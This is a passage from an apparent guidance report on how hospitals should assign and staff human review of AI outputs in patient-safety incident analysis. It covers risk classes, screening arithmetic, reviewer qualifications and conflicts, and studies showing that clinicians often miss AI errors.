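3. Would anyone downstream notice? A pharmacist who receives a report about a fall will see that the category is wrong. Omissions are harder to spot. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* makes this point about AI-drafted clinical notes, whose text does not always reveal what is missing or where the emphasis has changed.
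4. Does the output concern a named person, whether a patient or a member of staff?

An output needs full review if the law requires a person to make the judgement, if others will act on information it contains about a named individual, or if an error could be severe and either hard to undo or unlikely to be noticed. Reviewing a sample is enough when an error could mislead people but the hospital could easily correct it. Routine monitoring is enough for outputs that only help staff find or arrange material they will read anyway.

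| Output and its use | What an error could do | Would anyone notice? | Named person? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate detection that links two reports and leaves both open | Little; staff can undo the link | Yes, on reading them | Rarely | Routine monitoring |
| Duplicate detection that closes one report | Hide a separate event | Unlikely | Rarely | Full review |
| Category label for routing or charts | Delay a report or skew a trend; easy to correct | Often, by the team that receives the report | No | Sample |
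| Harm grade that sets the response | Prevent an investigation or miss a legal deadline | Seldom, if the grade is too low | Patient | Full review |
| Decision not to investigate | Leave a hazard in place | Almost never | Often a patient | Full review |
| Trend summary | Send money to the wrong problem; correctable later | Seldom, as readers see only totals | No | Sample; full review before a major decision |
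| Draft cause | Steer the team towards the wrong remedy | Only if the team gathers its own evidence | Often staff | Full review |
| Proposed action | Leave the hazard behind a weak remedy | Slowly, when events recur | Rarely | Full review |
| Text for a patient or regulator | Mislead people outside the hospital; hard to retract | Recipients often cannot tell | Usually | Full review |
| Finding about a member of staff | Damage a career | The person concerned, if they see it | Always | Full review |

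Duplicate detection can hide a pattern of repeated errors, even though it seems like a routine administrative task. Suppose the two nurses who made and corrected the same pump error before the morphine overdose had each filed a report. The reports would have come from the same ward in the same month, in nearly the same words. A tool that closed the second as a duplicate would have removed the best evidence that the pumps were at fault.

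Trend summaries need a check on the labels they are based on. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions and settings. Overall accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels in different versions. The same five topics were always the most common, but the top two changed places in three versions. A safety committee could reasonably rely on such a tool to show that falls and medication errors are both common, but it should not favour one over the other when funding programmes because it ranked first.

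A hospital that is unsure about an output can put it in a stricter class until it has evidence of its own. It can collect this evidence through silent deployment, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines as running a tool in the background and logging its outputs without showing them to decision-makers. The hospital later compares staff decisions with the tool's outputs.

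Most types of output in the table need full review, but a hospital produces most of these in small numbers. For example, it completes few investigations and writes few letters to families. Harm grades and decisions not to investigate are more numerous, because every incoming report must be graded and considered for investigation.

### Closing a case and raising its priority

Specialists are more likely to catch an AI error that raises a report's priority than one that lowers it. If a tool wrongly grades a bruise as severe harm, a specialist opens the report, sees the mistake and loses a few minutes. If it wrongly grades a morphine overdose as minor, the report may go unread.

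Reviewers can count false alarms, but missed events leave no record, so the tool appears more accurate than it is. If the hospital later trains a new model on its own decisions, as Chen and colleagues did, the training data will label the missed events as harmless.

US device law already applies this principle to software that prioritises radiology images. Under 21 CFR 892.2080 (reproduced by FindLaw), such software may notify clinicians of an urgent image, but it "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and every case still receives normal care by default. The rule does not cover incident reports, but a hospital could apply the same principle to them by letting a tool move a report up the queue while allowing only a person to move it down or close it.

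That principle has limits. If staff read only the top 200 reports, each report that moves into that group pushes another out. Han and colleagues warn that false alarms could also overwhelm safety managers.

### A worked example with 12,000 reports

Suppose a hospital receives 12,000 reports a year and 120 of them (1%, the same share as in Chen and colleagues' Canadian data) describe serious events. An AI tool with 90% sensitivity (recall) flags 108 of these and misses 12. If its specificity, the share of non-serious reports it correctly leaves unflagged, is also 90%, it wrongly flags 1,188 of the other 11,880.

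Staff therefore receive 1,296 flagged reports, of which one in twelve is serious. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 216 hours a year. Ten minutes is plausible for a careful check, since auditors of mental health notes in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* averaged 8.77 minutes per note before they had AI support and 8.06 minutes with it.

The other 10,704 reports contain the 12 missed events. The tool is right about 99.9% of the reports it leaves unflagged and only 8% of those it flags, but these figures don't justify checking only the flags. Serious events are so rare that the tool can be right about 99.9% of unflagged reports and still miss one in ten of these events.

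Suppose the hospital also checks a random 5% of the unflagged reports, which adds 535 reports and 89 hours of work. On average, the sample would contain 0.6 of the 12 missed events, and there is a 54% chance that it would contain none. A sample with no missed events would prove little, because even if there were nearly 60 among the unflagged reports, there would be about a 5% chance of drawing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12, staff would have to read about 2,370 unflagged reports, or 22% of them.

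Random samples are much better at measuring common errors. If the tool put 20% of reports in the wrong category, the same 535 reports would show the error rate to within three or four percentage points. Sampling therefore suits category labels but not decisions to close a case.

To catch rare errors, a hospital can choose which reports to check. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a proposal for checking AI used in diagnosis, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recommend reviewing cases that meet set triggers instead of a fixed share of all cases. Their triggers include rare or high-risk cases and answers that change when the model runs again. For incident reports, suitable triggers might be a transfer to intensive care, borrowed equipment or a score just below the threshold. A small random sample is still worth keeping, since triggers find only the kinds of error someone has anticipated.

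### Four ways to miss fewer events

The table compares the options, assuming that people recognise every serious event they review for ten minutes.

| Option | Reports people read | Hours a year | Serious events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reports only | 1,296 | 216 | 12 |
| Flagged reports and a 5% random sample | 1,831 | 305 | 11.4 on average |
| Lower threshold (95% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | 2,490 | 415 | 6 |
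| Second screen with independent errors | 2,376 | 396 | 1.2 on average |
| Every report for ten minutes | 12,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Flagged reports for ten minutes, the rest for two | 12,000 | 573 | Those of the 12 that a short reading misses |

With a lower threshold, the tool also flags reports it scores as less likely to be serious. In this example, that halves the misses but nearly doubles the work, adding about 33 hours for each additional event found. The 80% specificity is an assumption, and a weaker tool would do worse, as the model Beidler and colleagues tested on international reports did. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a study of messages from US Medicaid patients, the best screen with at least 85% sensitivity had a specificity of only 28%. It sent about 72% of the messages to clinicians, so it saved them little reading.

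In theory, adding a second screening tool is better than lowering the threshold. Suppose another tool, also with 90% sensitivity and specificity, screens the 10,704 unflagged reports. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it finds about 11 of the 12 missed events and adds 1,080 reports to the queue. This takes slightly less work than the lower threshold and misses far fewer events.

But two tools often fail on the same difficult cases. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than expected by chance. In their hypothetical example, a clinician and a model are both wrong 2.1 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With that much overlap, the two screens would together miss about 2.5 serious events instead of 1.2. If they missed exactly the same events, the second screen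 would find none of the 12.

Running the same model again with different instructions is a poor second screen. In Yorke's test, all eight versions gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. A different kind of check, such as fixed rules that pick out every report of a death or an unplanned move to intensive care, is more promising. The second screen should also run without access to the first one's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.

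A hospital with 120 serious events a year would struggle to show that two screens make independent errors. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the level expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, even a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The hospital should therefore treat the 1.2 missed events in the table as a best case.

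Having a person read every report would take 2,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is more than one full-time job. Readers would still miss some events, since staff often disagree about severity. But many reports are short. In the US department that Beidler and colleagues studied, the median report was 44 words long, which takes well under a minute to read. Giving each unflagged report a two-minute reading before closing it would take 573 hours. Nobody has measured how many of the 12 events such a quick reading would find, and a reader who knows that the tool has passed a report may read it less carefully.

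For a hospital with about 12,000 reports, this last option is the most defensible, because a person makes every decision to close a case and the tool only determines how long that person spends on it. Adding fixed rules as a second screen would add little work if the rules are narrow. A national system with millions of reports cannot have a person close every case, so it has to accept some misses and estimate how many there are.

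Real tools can make a very different mix of errors. In a test set of about 20,000 reports, the top 200 in Chen and colleagues' ranking contained 77% of the known high-severity events, compared with 21% when the researchers sorted by the reporters' own ratings. About four in five of the 200 reports in their ranking were high-severity, so reviewers would waste little time. But staff who stopped at 200 would leave nearly a quarter of the known severe events unread, along with any lower-ranked ones that the hospital had never recognised. Chen and colleagues suggest that future studies independently review a sample of reports that were never escalated.

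### Reviewing everything or reviewing by risk

Some authorities favour human approval of every output, at least in treatment. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. A universal rule is simple and spares the hospital from predicting which outputs will matter. A risk-based system would probably have classed "pump set incorrectly" as a routine report until the morphine overdose happened.

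The objection to reviewing every output is that reviewers run out of time. Toro-Tobon argues that this approach asks clinicians whose attention is already at its limit to also catch the errors of complex systems, and that it cannot serve as a failsafe. Naito (2026) expresses the constraint in *Flow-by-Flow* as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each needs and C is the time reviewers have. If a tool produces five outputs for each of 12,000 reports, and each output needs two minutes, full review takes 2,000 hours. With only 600 hours available, reviewers have 36 seconds per output, and their approval becomes a formality.

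Naito's model is theoretical, but he cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When examiners were promoted and had less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. A hospital that requires full review of every AI output may therefore get worse review of the few that matter most.

The alternative is to match review to risk. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), international guidance on monitoring the safety of medicines, says the extent and nature of human oversight "should be risk-based" (quoted in RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI*). *Balancing Innovation and Control*, on the EU's AI Act, likewise says that having a person oversee every output is neither practical nor necessary, and proposes oversight in proportion to the potential harm to patients.

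Risk-based review fails if the sorting is wrong. Naito notes that sorting by AI carries the AI's errors into the result, while sorting by people uses up the time it was meant to save. Yorke's experiment shows how fragile automatic sorting can be. She applied one rule to all eight versions of her classifier, sending an answer to a person if the model's score for it fell below 0.99. The rule flagged 41.0% of answers in one version and 0.9% in another. In the second of these, the model reasoned before it answered, and its scores were close to 1 even for many labels that differed from the human coding. Part of the gap may come from how she extracted the scores, since the method could read a score from before the final answer. A hospital could set a threshold that flags too few answers and not notice, because it would see only a shorter review queue.

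Naito's dilemma applies mainly to sorting outputs one at a time. The three classes sort outputs by type and use, so people can do the sorting once, before the tool goes live. A hospital can then use the model's confidence score to add reviews but never to remove them. For instance, a person could review every category label with a low score in addition to the regular sample, but every decision not to investigate would still get full review, even if its score was high.

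Sorting by type also goes wrong when the use of an output changes. A category label that began as an entry in a chart may, a year later, be used to decide which reports go to the investigation team, and it then needs a stricter class. The hospital should repeat the four tests whenever an output gets a new use or the reporting rules change. It should also check again when there is a new version of the model, and Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to arrange for vendors to tell them about such changes.

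If the outputs that need full review still exceed the time available, the hospital can have its AI tools produce fewer of them. For example, it can switch off draft causes for minor incidents if nobody has time to check them. Naito proposes limiting what enters review, but his proposal is meant for settings such as patent offices, where anyone may submit. Limiting staff reports in the same way would make hospitals miss more events, and they already hear about too few.

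## Who is qualified to review

A reviewer of record must be able to recognise a wrong output and be free to reject it, and no profession guarantees both. Regulators and professional bodies have set standards for people who lead investigations, assess the safety of health IT or oversee high-risk AI, but they did not write those standards for people who check a harm grade or cause proposed by AI. A hospital can combine the standards into five tests, which are good practice but not legally required.

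### Five tests for a reviewer

1. Knowledge of the care process. The reviewer knows how staff do this kind of work, and would see that a jump from 2 to 20 mL/hour of morphine is dangerous even if the report does not mention it.
2. Training in investigation. The reviewer can tell a cause from a restatement of the error and knows what evidence would support it.
3. Understanding of the tool's known errors. The reviewer knows, for example, that the tool tends to add contributing factors the reporter never mentioned.
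4. Independence from the event. The reviewer took no part in it, does not manage those who did, and has no stake in a particular answer.
5. Authority and time to reject the output. The reviewer can overrule the tool without asking permission or suffering for it, and has enough working hours to read the source.

Colleagues can fill some gaps in a reviewer's knowledge. For example, a safety officer who does not know infusion pumps can ask an engineer. But the reviewer of record must personally have the necessary authority and have had no part in the event, because an adviser cannot make up for a failure on either point. The reviewer must also know how the tool goes wrong, or they won't know when to ask for help. They need a lot of investigation training to review a draft cause, but very little to review a category label.

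On the third test, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, recommends teaching reviewers how a tool works, what its limits are and how it has failed, and showing them a sample of its wrong outputs. Reviewers may also need to know which kind of error does more damage. For a harm grade, that is a grade that is too low. A hospital's own corrected outputs make the best teaching examples, but a hospital without any can start with published ones, such as the Swiss report to which a model added a missing double-check.

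The same briefing shows why a reviewer needs more than formal authority. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with welfare claims and issued debt notices. Employees had to check the notices and could in theory override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. A hospital that judges its safety officer by the number of open reports creates similar pressure to accept a low grade and close the case.

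A hospital can work out in advance how many hours review will take, and it has to include those hours in somebody's job. In the example of 12,000 reports a year, having a person look at every report before closing it would take about 11 hours a week.

### What existing standards require

The National Patient Safety Foundation looks for these qualities in a team rather than in one person. Its investigation team includes an expert in the process under review, someone who does not know that process, and a leader skilled in the investigation method. It also suggests frontline staff, a patient representative, and people from pharmacy, engineering or IT, who tend to think in terms of systems. One member can fill several roles. All members need a basic grasp of human factors, meaning how the design of equipment and work can lead people to make mistakes. A manager may join only if the event happened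 outside their area and none of their staff are on the team, since people may not speak freely in front of their boss.

The Foundation has since merged with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI). IHI's *RCA2 FAQs and Recommended Resources* (2023) recommends that a senior leader, preferably the chief executive, chief operating officer or chief medical officer, formally charge the team with the investigation. Team members should get time for this work within their normal schedule. If they then don't do it, leaders should hold them to account as they would for any other duty.

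NHS England's *Patient safety incident response standards* (2022, updated January 2026) are more specific about training. They cover people who lead a "learning response", England's term for an investigation or another structured review of an incident. A lead must not have been involved in the incident or directly manage anyone who was, and must not work alone. NHS England recommends that leads hold a senior grade, Band 8a or above on the NHS pay scale. Leads need dedicated paid time, with someone covering their normal job if necessary.

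They must also complete two levels of the national patient safety syllabus and a course in systems-based investigation. At least half of the teaching must be live, and the course must assess what participants have learned. After that, leads keep up their training, meet other leads at least once a year and contribute to at least two responses a year. They should be able to handle conflicting information from different sources, a skill they also need when comparing an AI draft with interviews. But none of the course's 13 learning objectives concerns AI, so a fully trained lead may still fail the third test.

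England's clinical safety officers, who oversee the assessment of hazards in health IT, are better prepared for that test. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* requires the officer to be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, such as with the General Medical Council, and sufficient training in clinical safety and risk management. The training described in elearning for healthcare's *Digital Clinical Safety Training* consists of an intermediate online course, a practitioner course and a later refresher. North Central London ICB, a local NHS planning body, warns in *Digital clinical safety case report training for practices* that the practitioner course is not enough to prepare someone to do the job alone.

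These officers have little time to spare. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports on a 2025 survey of NHS organisations in England, which found that each organisation had on average the equivalent of one full-time officer. Written answers suggested that the officers' actual capacity is lower, because most do the work alongside another job. The survey also found that 70% of the 14,848 digital tools in use had no documented safety assurance. A hospital can reasonably ask its officer to assess an AI tool and brief the reviewers, but can hardly expect the officer to check every harm grade.

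The officers' standards are also dated. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not deal adequately with AI. Its consultation on revising them was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to a notice from SCSC, a British network for safety-critical systems.

In the United States, a hospital that reports a sentinel event works with a Joint Commission patient safety specialist. Each specialist is a clinician with a master's degree, holds IHI's Certified Professional in Patient Safety credential and has experience reviewing similar events. The Joint Commission does not require a hospital's own reviewers to have these qualifications. The requirement for experience with similar events is still worth copying, because someone who has investigated falls but never medication errors is poorly prepared to review a pump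 overdose.

The EU's AI Act requires those who oversee high-risk systems to have "competence, training and authority", but the European Commission's text of *Article 26* names no profession, degree or course. Many organisations offer an organisational chart as proof, a common evidence gap according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart shows who holds a post, but not whether that person understands the tool or has time to use their authority.

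Most incident analysis will fall outside those rules, but a lighter duty already applies to AI at any level of risk. Organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use it. Before an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, they had a stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

### Close to the process, but not to the event

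These standards seem to conflict on whether the people nearest to an event should help analyze it. The Joint Commission wants an analysis to include a process owner and people close to the process. An older checklist, the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Triage Questions*, likewise requires leaders and those most closely involved in the processes and systems to participate. But the National Patient Safety Foundation keeps everyone involved in the event off the team.

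Distinguishing the process from the event resolves the conflict. A nurse from another ward who programs morphine pumps every week is close to the process but had nothing to do with the overdose. In *ED Accreditation Update*, Doug Bonacum, who co-chaired the project behind the Foundation's guidance, asks for a colleague who "does the work but was not involved in the actual event".

People involved in an event should contribute to the review but not serve on the review team. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement uses "team member" to mean someone with the final say over the findings. The team should interview those involved, ask them what would prevent a recurrence, and tell them which actions it chose. If they were on the team, colleagues might soften what they say to spare someone in distress. Those involved might also judge themselves too harshly and call for measures that others consider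 unnecessary. Less often, they might steer the team away from their own part in the event.

Guilt is a particular danger when an AI draft blames the person reviewing it. If a manager had only asked the nurse in the morphine case to approve the draft, the nurse might well have agreed, and the hospital would have taken this as confirmation instead of learning about the second type of pump.

Patrice Spath, a consultant and adviser to the newsletter *Hospital Peer Review*, would let staff involved in an incident join the team investigating it wherever this works well. In *Root cause analysis is not enough*, she reports that many organisations do this and often get successful investigations with strong actions. She argues that only interviewing these staff keeps them from helping to find and fix the problems.

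Her case rests on experience, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement presents its view as its authors' opinion, so neither side has much data. A hospital with good results from mixed teams has some reason to keep them. It has much less reason to make an involved nurse the reviewer of record, because the nurse would be accepting or rejecting a statement about their own conduct.

England's standards give involved staff a role beyond being interviewed. NHS England wants everyone affected, including staff, patients and families, to be able to read the draft report and suggest changes. The investigating organisation may decline a suggestion but must explain why. If AI wrote the draft, the investigation team should check it first, so that a nurse or a grieving family does not receive an unverified accusation.

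Involving process owners in a review requires similar care. In the morphine case, the head of the equipment service was responsible for the pumps that reached the ward without dose limits. The team needs the head's knowledge, but the head has an obvious interest in an explanation that blames the nurse. The head, or a delegate, should therefore give evidence and comment on the draft but leave the decision to others.

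### What each role can judge

The table applies the five tests to the people a hospital is likely to consider as reviewers, assuming each is competent in their own job and has learned how the tool fails.

| Role | Can judge alone | Cannot judge alone | Typical conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality manager | Category labels; whether a trend matches the reports behind it; whether an action has an owner and a measure | Clinical severity; whether a cause is plausible | Answers for the performance figures that the labels feed |
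| Patient safety officer | Whether to investigate a clear case; whether an analysis is thorough | Specialist clinical or technical questions | Has a backlog to clear; may have championed the tool |
| Risk manager | Reporting deadlines; confidentiality | Causes; degree of harm | Works to limit claims, so may prefer a lower grade or vaguer wording |
| Treating clinician | Nothing as reviewer of record; can point out factual errors about the care | Cause, grade or findings about colleagues | Guilt, reputation or fear of discipline |
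| Uninvolved clinician of the same specialty | Harm grade; clinical plausibility of a cause | Equipment faults; what happened on that ward | Loyalty to colleagues; may share the habits that led to the event |
| Pharmacist | Whether a drug or dose was wrong; the stage at which a medication error arose | Causes outside the medication process | Pharmacy may have dispensed the drug or set the dose limits |
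| Device engineer | Device logs and settings; whether a device worked as designed | Harm; why staff used the device as they did | May have maintained or approved the device |
| Informatics staff | Whether the tool received the full report; which version ran; known error patterns | Whether an output is clinically right | May have chosen or configured the tool |
| Patient or relative | Nothing as reviewer of record; can correct what they saw, heard or were told, and describe lasting effects | System causes; events out of their sight | Grief or a legal claim |

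The patient safety officer is the natural default reviewer. The comparable role in English organisations is the Patient Safety Specialist. NHS England's *Patient Safety Specialists* requires the responsible executive director to consider the national role requirements before naming one. But even a very good safety specialist may know nothing about radiotherapy or the model that sorts the reports. An officer who is not a health professional also cannot give the professional opinion on harm that England's duty of candour requires.

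In small hospitals, the patient safety officer is often also the risk manager, so the same person has to find out what went wrong and limit claims. If that person lowers a harm grade assigned by AI or softens a letter to a family, an uninvolved clinician should confirm the change.

Clinicians of the same specialty are usually the best judges of harm, but they can miss the same problems. Nurses on a neighbouring ward might also correct a misplaced decimal on the pump several times a month and consider it routine. Someone who does not know the process, whom the National Patient Safety Foundation includes on the review team, is more likely to ask why nurses have to correct the pump at all.

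The Foundation describes patients and relatives as "among the most important witnesses for many adverse events". A daughter at the bedside might remember, for example, that the patient had become hard to wake an hour before anyone looked at the pump, which no summary of the staff's report could contain. The Foundation recommends that the team interview patients and relatives, and that a different person represent the patient's view on the team. This representative should have no link to the patients or families involved, have learned about the legal protections for such reviews, and sign a confidentiality form.

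### Matching outputs to reviewers

The next table lists the reviewer of record for each output that needs full review or a sample check. Consultees give their view before the reviewer decides. These assignments are a starting point for a medium-sized hospital. The reviewer must always be someone who had no part in the event.

| AI output | Reviewer of record | Required consultees |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a report as a duplicate | Patient safety officer or specialist | Both reporters, if the accounts differ in any detail |
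| Category label (sample) | Quality manager | Pharmacist for medication errors; device engineer for equipment |
| Harm grade that sets the response | Clinician with safety training | Treating team, for facts about the patient's condition |
| Decision not to investigate | Patient safety officer | Clinician of the relevant specialty; device engineer if equipment was involved |
| Trend summary | Quality manager | Informatics staff; patient safety officer before a major decision |
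| Draft cause | Leader of the investigation team, for the team | People involved; process owner; pharmacist or engineer as the case requires |
| Proposed action | Leader of the investigation team; a senior executive then approves the action | Staff who would carry it out; process owner |
| Text for a patient or family | Clinician who leads the conversation with them | Investigation leader, on what is established; risk manager |
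| Text for a regulator | Patient safety officer | Risk manager; investigation leader |
| Finding about a member of staff | Senior manager under the personnel procedure, outside the safety investigation | The person concerned; personnel department |

Cases in the last row need a separate process. The National Patient Safety Foundation forbids using an investigation's findings to discipline, shame or punish staff. A team that finds a possible crime, patient abuse, substance abuse or a deliberately unsafe act should refer the event to the authority that set up the team. NHS England allows referral for individual performance review or discipline only after wilful harm or neglect. So if an AI tool writes that a nurse was careless, the investigation team should remove that judgement from its draft, rather than approve or correct it, and look for the system causes of the error.

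Under England's standards, people in oversight roles, such as executives, should recognise when a proposed action fails to address the system, for example because it only revises a policy without anyone having studied how staff really work. Language models readily propose such actions, so the executive who approves the plan needs this skill as much as the investigators do.

### One reviewer or a panel

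One reviewer is enough when a written scale or rule governs the output and one person can pass all five tests for it. The National Patient Safety Foundation has an individual, not a committee, apply its risk matrix to new events, reasoning that a well-designed scale needs no group discussion and that waiting for a meeting causes delay. The same reasoning applies to most AI harm grades and category labels.

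A second opinion is worth the time when a severity grade is close to the threshold for an investigation. Staff often disagree about severity, so one person's borderline judgement is a weak reason to close a case. Requiring two people to review every false alarm would be wasteful.

Draft causes and action plans for serious events need review by a panel, because no one person knows enough about pumps, nursing shifts and dose limits. NHS Scotland's *CSO and CSE Skillset* describes a similar approach to assessing health IT, in which project teams combine clinical safety officers with clinical safety engineers. But three two-hour meetings of five people take 30 hours of staff time, not counting interviews and reading. A hospital can spare that time for a few dozen investigations a year, but not for its daily reports.

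EU law requires a two-person check of AI in one situation. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The same separation is worth adopting when a second person reviews a patient safety incident.

A panel still needs one reviewer of record. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends assigning each corrective action to an individual because a committee dilutes accountability, and a panel deciding on a draft cause can have the same problem. The team leader should record the panel's decision and any disagreement, and be accountable for the decision.

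### Small hospitals

In a hospital with one pharmacist and two anaesthetists, almost everyone with the right knowledge may have been involved in the event or work closely with somebody who was. The hospital can bring in outside expertise and let one person fill several roles, but it should not let anyone review an AI output about their own work, even if nobody else is available.

The simplest remedy is for neighbouring hospitals to lend each other an uninvolved clinician or pharmacist when needed. The National Patient Safety Foundation allows outside experts on a team as long as this does not compromise the investigation's confidentiality, so the hospitals should agree the legal terms in advance. Hospitals in the same group can share a reviewer. If a general practice lacks the expertise to assess the safety of the tool itself, NHS England suggests that it ask its commissioning body or local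 network for advice.

If an accredited US hospital reports a sentinel event to the Joint Commission, one of its specialists can also help the hospital analyse the causes, but the Commission will then assess the result.

Outside help takes time to arrange, and a harm grade is often needed sooner. A small hospital can keep a rota of two or three trained people from different departments, so that at least one is usually independent of any given event. The National Patient Safety Foundation suggests a similar system for investigations, in which each department names one or two people to be on call every week. If no independent reviewer is available in time, the safest course is to treat the event as serious until one is.

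### Vendor staff

A tool's developers know its errors better than anyone in the hospital. They can explain why it misreads certain reports, help train reviewers and investigate a run of bad outputs. But they seldom know the ward, and they have no authority to commit the hospital to action. They also have a commercial incentive to approve outputs, because rejections make their product look less accurate.

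Under England's rules for health IT, the manufacturer and the organisation that uses the product must each appoint their own clinical safety officer, according to NHS England. A general practice must do its own risk assessment even after the manufacturer has completed one. By the same logic, a vendor's approval of an output should not replace the hospital's.

Some vendors may offer paid review by experienced nurses or investigators, who could easily pass the first three tests. A hospital could let them raise a report's priority or prepare a recommendation, while its own reviewer of record makes every decision to lower a grade or close a case. A firm that did not sell the tool would have less of a conflict of interest, but the hospital would still be responsible for the outcome.

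### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI tool can read every report in full at any hour, does not tire and has no colleagues to protect. The best models are also accurate on well-defined tasks, such as applying a written reporting rule to a complete account. A hurried person might well do worse, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to object to AI reviewers, and will probably become weaker.

A second AI does well on some of the five tests and fails others. It has broad medical knowledge, but its information about the ward is limited to its data. It can check whether a draft follows the rules for stating a cause, and staff can give it a list of the first tool's typical errors. It took no part in the event, but it may share the first tool's errors, as the versions of Yorke's classifier shared errors with one another. Two models from different developers may share fewer errors.

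The fifth test rules out a second AI as the reviewer of record, because an AI tool cannot be held accountable for closing a case. Whoever configured it would in practice be making the decision for thousands of reports at once. Where EU law requires oversight of high-risk AI, the European Commission's text also reserves that oversight for "natural persons".

A second AI tool can still do much of the checking. It could mark every cause in a draft that lacks evidence, list what a summary omits from the original report, and send each disagreement with the first tool to a person. For outputs that need only a sample check or routine monitoring, it could examine all of them, where people would look at a few. As with a confidence score, the hospital should use it to add human reviews and never to remove them.

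## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Human reviewers miss many AI errors, even when they are qualified and know that the AI can be wrong. In experiments, they have caught from about a fifth to four-fifths of the errors, depending on the kind of error and how the researchers counted.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from clinical tasks, such as reading scans and answering patients' messages. No published study appears to have tested how well people review AI-drafted root cause analyses, so conclusions about that kind of review are inferred from the clinical tasks.

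### Experiments with wrong AI outputs

Raj Ratwani directs a human factors centre at MedStar Health, a US health system. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he describes simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using an AI draft that contained an error, and three-quarters of the physicians missed it. He did not give the number of physicians or messages, so the figure is only a rough guide. Like the IHI Lucian Leape Institute, he blames the limits of human vigilance rather than the physicians.

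*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial in real care at a children's emergency department. Researchers assigned 153 children to receive either a discharge document that staff assembled from standard templates or one that a language model drafted. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors reviewed each draft before signing it, and the researchers counted the model's errors that remained.

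The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Two other studies also used errors the AI made on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them.

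| Task | Source of the errors | Outcome when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering patients' messages | Planted | 25% of physicians caught the error |
| Rating mammograms | Planted | Correct ratings: 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced, 46% for very experienced |
| Answering dermatology questions | The model's own | Physicians who were right at first kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%) |
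| Diagnosing lung disease | The model's own | The final diagnosis differed from the AI's in 27 of 120 observations (23%) |
| Discharge documents: unsupported additions | The model's own | Doctors removed 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Discharge documents: wrongly expanded abbreviations | The model's own | Doctors corrected 6 of 22 (27%) |

These percentages measure different things. The dermatology figure covers only physicians who already had the right answer, so it measures how well they resisted bad advice. The lung figure includes difficult cases that the pathologists had also got wrong without AI. In the mammogram study, all three groups of radiologists answered correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

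The discharge trial is the most useful for a hospital planning a review, because it shows how well the same doctors caught different kinds of error in the same documents. They did three times better at catching invented statements, which stand out to someone who has just treated the child, than at catching wrongly expanded abbreviations, which look like ordinary medical terms. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully.

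The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians as seriously consequential. The same kind of mistake could matter more in an incident report. For example, "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, which are very different drugs. A reviewer who sees only the expanded name has no reason to question it.

People who have been taught about AI errors can still miss them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

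The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages seem to cover all six cases. If so, the drop on the three cases with wrong advice was probably about twice as large.

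The Pakistani trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap may partly reflect the lack of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

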